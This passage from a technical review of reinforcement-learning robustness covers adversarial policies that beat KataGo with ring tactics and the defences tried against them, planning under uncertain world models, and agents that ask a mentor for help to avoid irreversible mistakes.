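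The adversary was a second program trained only to defeat KataGo. It played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it improved. It learned only from its own moves. To plan ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Its training took less than 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring, and loses a large part of the board. The trick also works against other leading Go programs, and human experts can carry it out without a computer's help.

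The adversary is otherwise bad at Go. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that he and his colleagues had beaten it "fairly easily". It therefore beat KataGo by exploiting a specific gap in the program's knowledge. Searching further ahead helped KataGo, but it lost 72 percent of games even when it examined 10 million positions per move. The search uses the network's estimates of who is winning to decide which moves to explore, and those estimates were wrong for rings. As with the edge-of-reach states described earlier, having a perfect model of the environment didn't protect the agent from bad value estimates.

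### Three defences and their failures

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's practice games, at first 0.08 percent, from positions with rings. The retrained program no longer lost to the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new adversaries against it and two other defences.

In one of these, Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. The other used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and its developer had suspected that this made it evaluate large groups by rules that only work locally. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program based on a vision transformer, which can relate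 distant parts of the board directly.

| Defence | New attack | Positions searched per move by the defender | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Practice from ring positions | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Nine-round arms race | Final adversary of the race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
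| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these attacks use rings except the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing. The defences had some effect, since the newly trained adversary in the fourth row won only 4 percent of games when the defender searched 4,096 positions per move, whereas the original attack had worked well against much deeper search. But adversaries still took much less computation to train than their opponents. That adversary needed less than 5 percent as much, and the final adversary of the arms race needed 26 percent.

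The program that came out of the arms race had learned to beat every earlier adversary, but it hadn't learned the general idea behind the defence. To a person, the new rings look much like the old ones and are no harder to defend against, and a novice can learn the defence from a short explanation. Since the transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. Playing only against a copy of itself may give a program little incentive to explore positions that both sides misjudge in the same way.

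More recent evidence about the weakness is informal. In August 2026, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb", even after giving the program a head start of nine stones, as 凤凰网 reported in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). He did not present test games, so we can't tell which versions this applies to. KataGo's release notes, in *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) and earlier versions, mention an experimental feature that helps with blind spots in general. For the feature to help, somebody has to find a line of play in which the program will see a move it had missed. If a user leads the program into that line, it can use what it learned there when it returns to the earlier position.

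The South Korean professional Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo in a widely reported match in July 2026, but he did so with strong conventional play under favourable conditions, so the result doesn't show whether KataGo can now handle rings. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that he won the deciding third game by 11.5 points. He started each game with two extra stones, worth about 17 points. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) adds that he had five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move, and that he won the second game by protecting his lead.

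### Can training cover everything that matters?

Jeen (2025), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts two views of how accurately anyone could simulate the world. The big world hypothesis, discussed in an earlier section, holds that the world will always be too large and complex to model accurately. The *platonic representation hypothesis* holds that deep networks are converging toward a shared statistical model of reality. If that is right, most new situations might resemble what a network has already learned, given enough varied experience. Jeen is closer to the first view, arguing that simulators learned from data will only ever be approximately right, so some mismatch between training and use is inevitable.

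The robot hand's policy didn't need an accurate simulation of the real cube, because it could work out the relevant properties by handling the cube. This supports the optimists on one important point, that mismatch may be inevitable and still do little harm if the real conditions fall within the range the policy has learned to adapt to.

The number of situations covered is a poor measure of safety. Suppose the robot fails only on the one table in a million that has six extreme properties. It will hardly ever fail if it meets new tables at random, but a customer who owns such a table will see it fail every day, and a competitor who wants it to fail can build one. In Go, KataGo's weakness with rings was harmless as long as its opponents played normally, but it became a serious problem once somebody looked for a way to win. An agent's average performance over random situations is therefore weak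 evidence of how it will do against an opponent who has studied it.

Whether variety could eventually protect such an agent depends partly on how much computation it takes to find its weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues found that training a program against any one known attack takes little computation, so a large enough collection of attacks might make it safe. In their arms race, however, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them. Faster searches would help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents one called MADRID, which doesn't have to train an adversary before looking for situations where a trained agent fails. Tseng and colleagues also suggest letting the defender keep learning while adversaries try to exploit it, so that an attack that works once may stop working.

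## How should an agent act when its model is incomplete?

The robot has to put ten blocks on their marks on an unfamiliar, shiny table. It can carry each block with its arm, which is slow but works on any surface and gives a reward of 0.5 per block. It can also use a spring that always shoves with the same force. On a rough surface, a shove puts the block on its mark, for a reward of 1. On a slippery one, the block falls off the edge, for a reward of −2. The robot's model predicts a rough surface, and this has been true of 80 percent of similar tables.

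| Response | First move | Expected total | Expected total if a fall costs 50 and ends the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the model | Shove | 4 | −2 |
| Plan for the worst case | Carry | 5 | 5 |
| Penalize uncertainty | Carry, if the penalty is large enough | 5 | 5 |
| Learn by trying | Shove, or carry if a fall costs 50 | 8.5 | 5 |
| Ask a technician, at a cost of 1 | Ask | 8 | 8 |

A robot that trusts its model keeps shoving blocks even when they fall. A robot that learns from the result shoves one of the ten blocks and continues shoving only if that works. It earns a reward of 10 on a rough surface, while on a slippery one it loses 2 on the first block and then earns 4.5 by carrying the other nine.

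### Planning for the worst case

In 2005, Iyengar and, independently, Nilim and El Ghaoui developed methods for planning in a *robust MDP*. Instead of one set of transition probabilities, the designer specifies a set P(s,a) of candidate distributions for each state and action. The agent then looks for the policy with the best worst-case return:

V(s) = maxₐ min over p in P(s,a) of [r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′) V(s′)].

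The minimum selects the worst distribution separately for each state and action, so the agent can solve the equation by repeated updates, much as in an ordinary MDP. For the ten blocks, the candidates are a rough and a slippery surface. A shove is worth −2 in the worst case and carrying is worth 0.5, so the robot carries the blocks.

If the real probabilities are in the set, the real return is at least V. But an opponent with this much freedom can combine misfortunes that would never occur together. In the earlier example, the block never really falls off the table, but a set that allows errors of one percentage point lets the opponent halve the plan's value when γ is 0.99. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) cites experiments by Gaskett in which extreme worst-case planning did more harm than good.

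A smaller set of models makes the agent less timid, but it may leave out the true model. If the designer allows coefficients of friction from 0.2 to 0.4 and the edge is 30 centimetres away, the highest safe release speed is 1.08 metres per second. On plastic with a coefficient of 0.1, a block released at that speed needs 60 centimetres to stop. Cohen and Hutter add that these methods need approximately correct probabilities in every state, including those where the agent fails. To learn those probabilities from experience, an agent would have to enter the failure states it is supposed to avoid.

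A less extreme version averages over several bad cases. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) studies a simulated plant-watering robot that can't always observe its reward, just as a real one would get no feedback while its owners were away. A network extrapolates the missing rewards, sometimes wrongly, so the training method samples N reward models and improves the policy against the average of the k models that rate it lowest. Suppose one of ten sampled models predicts a reward of −2 for a shove and the others predict a reward of 1. The average over all ten is 0.7, and our robot shoves. The average over the worst five is only 0.4, so it carries instead. The method made the agents more cautious where they couldn't observe rewards, but it only helps if some of the sampled models predict the bad outcome.

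### Penalizing what the model doesn't know

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has to allow for the gaps in its model in advance. MOPO, which Yu, Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains the policy in a learned model with a lower reward wherever the model is uncertain:

r̂(s,a) − λu(s,a).

Here r̂ is the predicted reward, and u(s,a) must be at least as large as the model's real one-step error. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and u bounds the total variation distance between the predicted and real next-state distributions, a prediction that assigns probability u to the wrong next states can change the return by at most γu/(1−γ), as in the simulation lemma. With λ = γ/(1−γ), a policy's penalized return is therefore never higher than its real return.

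Let U(π) be the total discounted uncertainty that policy π meets in the model, and let π̂ be the policy with the highest penalized return. Then for every policy π,

J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λU(π).

The result holds because the real return of π̂ is at least its penalized return, which is at least the penalized return of π. The penalized return of π is below its real return by at most λU(π) for the model's errors plus λU(π) for the penalty. So if some good policy stays where the model is accurate, the agent will do nearly as well as that policy.

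For γ = 0.99, this λ is 99, and an uncertainty of 1 percent cancels almost all of the reward for a step. Designers usually choose a smaller λ by experiment. In the decision about the blocks, the best and worst results of a shove differ by 3, so a penalty of 3u is reasonable. The robot carries when u = 0.2, because a shove then scores only 0.4, but it shoves when u = 0.1, because the score rises to 0.7.

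MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues published in the same year, uses a sharp boundary. It classifies each combination of state and action as known or unknown. In the model, every unknown combination leads to an artificial state that the agent can never leave, where it receives a penalty at each step. Let α be the largest model error among the known combinations, and T the step at which the best policy first does something unknown. With rewards between −1 and 1, a penalty of −1 and perfect planning from the right starting states, the agent's return falls short of the best by at most

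4γα/(1−γ)² + 2E[γᵀ]/(1−γ).

Suppose γ = 0.99, so that returns range from −100 to 100, and the model is perfect on known combinations, so that only the second term remains. The shortfall is then at most 1.3 if the best policy stays within known combinations for 500 steps, and at most 73 if it leaves them after 100.

Both guarantees depend on a sound estimate of uncertainty, which the practical algorithms lack. MOPO uses the largest standard deviation that any model in an ensemble predicts, and MOReL classifies a combination as unknown when the models' predictions differ too much. Frauenknecht and colleagues state that their method, MACURA, requires the assumption that sufficiently flexible networks are accurate when they agree. On the slippery floor described earlier, disagreement fell while the error nearly tripled, so a penalty based on disagreement would have made the agent less careful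 there.

### Staying close to a policy that works

Deep SPI, described earlier, limits how far each update moves the policy instead of penalizing uncertain states. Delgrange and colleagues prove that the real improvement from an update is at least the improvement predicted by the model, minus an allowance for error of

L · e · [1/(1/D − γ) + 1/(1−γ)].

L is the average length of an episode, D is the largest factor by which the update raises any action's probability, and e is a weighted sum of the model's average errors in predicting rewards and transitions. The agent can estimate e from data that the old policy collected, which is an advantage over bounds that need the model's largest error anywhere. For γ = 0.9, D = 1.05, episodes of 20 steps and e = 0.001, the allowance is about 0.6. An update with a predicted improvement of 1 would then actually improve the policy by at least 0.4.

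The theorem requires D to be less than 1/γ. With γ = 0.99, no action's probability may rise by more than about 1 percent of its current value in one update. The algorithm itself only discourages larger changes, as PPO does. The theorem also requires the new policy to choose from exactly the same actions as the old one, so it doesn't cover a robot that starts to use the spring after always carrying.

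Deep SPI also addresses a subtler gap, where the agent's internal representation merges two situations that need different actions. In one of Delgrange and colleagues' examples, an action earns 2 in a common situation but loses 2/ε in a similar-looking one that occurs with probability ε. If ε is 10 percent, choosing that action in both situations loses 0.2 on average. In a small maze based on this principle, PPO merged the two situations and chose the safe action in both, with a return of about 4.8. Deep SPI learned to distinguish them and reached about 8. A variant that trained its policy only on imagined rollouts made progress in several Atari games, but its median score was lower than PPO's.

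### Learning while acting

All these methods give up the extra reward on the 80 percent of tables where shoving works. An agent that can learn as it goes should also count the *value of information*, the improvement in later decisions that an action's result makes possible. Let p be the robot's probability that the surface is rough. With ten blocks left, the best expected total is the larger of

5 and 2.5 + 7.5p,

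where 5 comes from carrying every block and the other expression from shoving once and then deciding. The robot should try a shove if p is above 33 percent. With only one block left, it has no use for the information and should shove only if p is above 83 percent.

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, extend this kind of planning to changes in many parts of an environment. Their example is a delivery rover that learned to drive in cities with mild weather and then has to work where friction, visibility and mechanical wear are different. The planner has a causal model and a list of possible changes, each of which is an intervention on some of the model's variables. It keeps a joint probability b(s,σ) for every state s and possible change σ. After action a and observation o, the new probability is proportional to

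P(o|s′) · Σ b(s,σ) P(s′|s,a;σ),

where the sum runs over the previous states s. For instance, an observation that is twice as likely on a slippery surface as on a rough one raises our robot's probability of a slippery surface from 20 to 33 percent. This resembles the epistemic POMDP, except that the designer supplies the candidate worlds.

Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that, for a plan of fixed length, the best achievable value is still the maximum of several linear functions of these probabilities, like the two expressions for the ten blocks. Standard exact methods for POMDPs rely on this structure, so they still apply. In practice the number of linear functions can grow very quickly with the length of the plan.

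The result also assumes that the real change is on the list. Even unlimited data may not identify it. If a fair coin starts to land heads 75 percent of the time, something may be turning half of the tails into heads, or it may be turning all of the tails into heads and half of the heads into tails. Both changes would produce the same frequencies.

### Mistakes that can't be undone

When a fall has a penalty of 50 and ends the job, trying a shove has an expected total reward of −2, so a robot that knows the odds carries every block and never finds out whether the spring would have worked. If the robot wrongly puts the chance of a slippery surface at 5 percent, the expected total appears to be 7, so it tries the shove. Its safety depends on a probability it can't check without risking a fall.

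*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls the general difficulty the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to know which is which. No algorithm can guarantee a good result in this situation. Most theories of learning avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can always recover or that someone regularly resets it to the start. Others compare the agent's performance only with what it could still achieve from the states it reached. By that standard, an agent in Hell performs perfectly because all its remaining actions are equally bad.

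Asking a technician who knows the surface removes the problem for the ten blocks. This reduces the robot's reward by 1, and the robot then earns 10 or 5, for an expected total of 8 regardless of the penalty for a fall. It is harder to decide when the robot should ask.

### Asking when someone else might do much better

Cohen and Hutter combine asking with worst-case planning. Their agent assigns a probability to each of many world models and updates these probabilities with experience. It takes the most probable models until they cover a share β of the total probability, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case return among them. With β = 0.7, the robot considers only the rough surface and shoves, but with β = 0.95 it considers both surfaces and carries.

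At each step, the agent also samples one world model and one model of its mentor's behavior, according to their probabilities. The mentor chooses the action if its value in that sampled world exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's and that the probability of asking the mentor goes to zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor. For example, if heads earns 1, tails earns 0.5 and the mentor always tosses a fair coin, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

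Their main safety result concerns any event E that has never happened, such as a particular kind of accident. Let w be the initial probability of the true world model. Now imagine a copy of that model in which all rewards are zero forever once E happens, and let c be the copy's initial probability divided by w. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own choice is at least

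1 − (1 − β)/(c·w).

The true model and its doomed copy make the same predictions until E happens, so no experience before then can make the copy less probable relative to the true model. As long as the agent considers the copy, any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. This holds even if nobody has described E to the agent or thought of it beforehand.

The agent may need to be extremely cautious. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.1, a 99 percent guarantee requires β = 0.99999. The agent's collection of models must also include the true world and the doomed copy, and computing the probabilities is infeasible for a collection that large. The results on performance and asking apply in the limit of infinite time, so they don't bound the number of questions the agent asks.

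### How many questions are enough?

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives such a bound. In its setting, the agent's action at each step has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these probabilities across steps. The agent never observes the probabilities and can learn only by asking a mentor what to do.

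Even with a perfectly safe mentor to ask for help, an agent can provably have almost no chance of avoiding catastrophe. In one construction, the agent faces a million decisions spread over 10,000 kinds of situation, and knowing the right choice in one kind doesn't help with the others. The agent asks about 300 kinds and guesses between two actions in the rest. Each wrong guess has at most a 0.005 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and half that on average. But the agent makes nearly half a million wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is less than one in 100,000.

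The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary sense. Plaut and colleagues also assume *local generalization*: in any situation, using the mentor's action from another situation reduces the payoff by at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. Their algorithm follows its current guess about the mentor's policy, but it asks the mentor occasionally at random and whenever the mentor has never chosen its planned action in a similar enough situation. The random questions keep the number of mistakes low, and the questions about unfamiliar situations keep each mistake small.

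Over T steps, in situations described by n numbers, the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe falls short of the mentor's by an amount that shrinks roughly like T^(−1/(2n+1)). The number of questions the agent asks grows roughly like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Leaving out constants and logarithms, this allows the agent to ask questions at 10 percent of a million steps for n = 1, 25 percent for n = 2 and 72 percent for n = 10. A camera image contains thousands of numbers, so the guarantee is useful in practice only if a few features capture what matters.

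The later paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in MDPs with irreversible actions and infinitely many states. It compares the total rewards of the agent and the mentor when each follows its own path from the same start, so an agent in Hell counts as a failure. The agent's shortfall in reward and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than the number of steps. The mentor can be imperfect, but the agent is only guaranteed to approach the mentor's performance.

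Both papers assume that the mentor's choice depends only on information the agent also has. A technician who touches the plastic and feels that it is smooth breaks this assumption. If plastic and wood look the same to the camera, a robot that has asked about wood sees nothing unfamiliar and doesn't ask again.

Cohen and Hutter also give a reason to have the mentor choose the action instead of approving the agent's plans. People may fail to recognize a complicated sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never carry it out themselves.

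### Was the model wrong, or the planner?

After a failure, designers must decide whether to improve the model or the way the agent uses it. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that watching the agent may never show which to improve. In a version of the paper's example, a robot can push a block along the left, middle or right side of a table, and only the right side is sure to work. The planner compares only the left and the middle. The model predicts that every route fails, so the planner breaks the tie by going left, and the block misses its target.

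If the middle route would have worked, the model caused the loss, because the same planner with a correct model would have chosen that route. If the middle route would also have failed, the planner caused the loss by ignoring the right-hand side. The robot goes left every time, so both cases produce exactly the same record, and collecting more data doesn't help. A monitor that looks for prediction errors finds nothing either, because the model's prediction for the left route is correct. In the worst case, any estimate of the planner's share of the loss is wrong by at least half of the total loss.

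To find out why its model failed, an agent has to try the relevant untested action, usually more than once. Zhu and colleagues built 400 pairs of small simulated worlds that differed only in the effect of one action the agent had not tried. From the agent's record alone, they could identify the source of the failure 50 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. With enough trials of the right actions, they could always identify it.

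### Acting only when the gain exceeds the possible error

Zhu and colleagues' rule for using a model doesn't require knowing who was at fault in the past. It compares a proposed action with a reference action, and accepts the proposal only if

S − B − ξ > 0,

where S is the predicted gain, B is a bound on how wrong the model could be about that gain, and ξ allows for random error in estimating S. For the robot, the predicted gain from shoving a block instead of carrying it is 0.5. If B is 0.3 and ξ is 0.1, it shoves. If B is 0.6, it carries, and the shove becomes a candidate for further testing. In another set of small simulated worlds, accepting every change with a predicted gain did harm in 5.1 percent of 11,520 cases, and the rule reduced this to 0.3 percent.

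They also tried the rule on language models that use software tools. Llama-3.1-8B chose a function and its inputs. A second language model, serving as the world model, suggested a revised call and predicted its consequences. The table gives the percentage of completely correct calls on three benchmarks.

| When to accept the revision | BFCL v4 | API-Bank | NexusRaven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 69.12 | 64.96 | 56.29 |
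| Always | 22.50 | 66.73 | 63.21 |
| When the world model is confident | 35.12 | 88.58 | 82.39 |
| When repeated predictions agree | 46.38 | 97.24 | 96.54 |
| When the gain exceeds the error bounds | 78.12 | 98.62 | 98.11 |

On BFCL v4, always following the world model was far worse than ignoring it, and the rule was better than both. But the reported figures can't all be right. Zhu and colleagues report that all the methods considered the same revisions, and that the rule accepted 55.62 percent of them on BFCL v4. Only 22.50 percent of the revisions were correct. Even if the rule had accepted every correct revision, and every original call it kept was correct, its success rate could have been at most 66.88 percent. On API-Bank, rejecting 0.39 percent of the revisions supposedly raised success from 66.73 to 88.58 percent. The results from the simulated worlds are therefore better evidence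 for the rule than the tool-use results.

Zhu and colleagues set B by comparing predicted with actual gains on a fifth of each benchmark's requests, then tested the rule on the rest. Calibrating B this way keeps the share of prediction errors larger than B below a chosen level, but only if new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. A robot that calibrated B on wooden tables would have no such guarantee on plastic ones, where B could be far too small.
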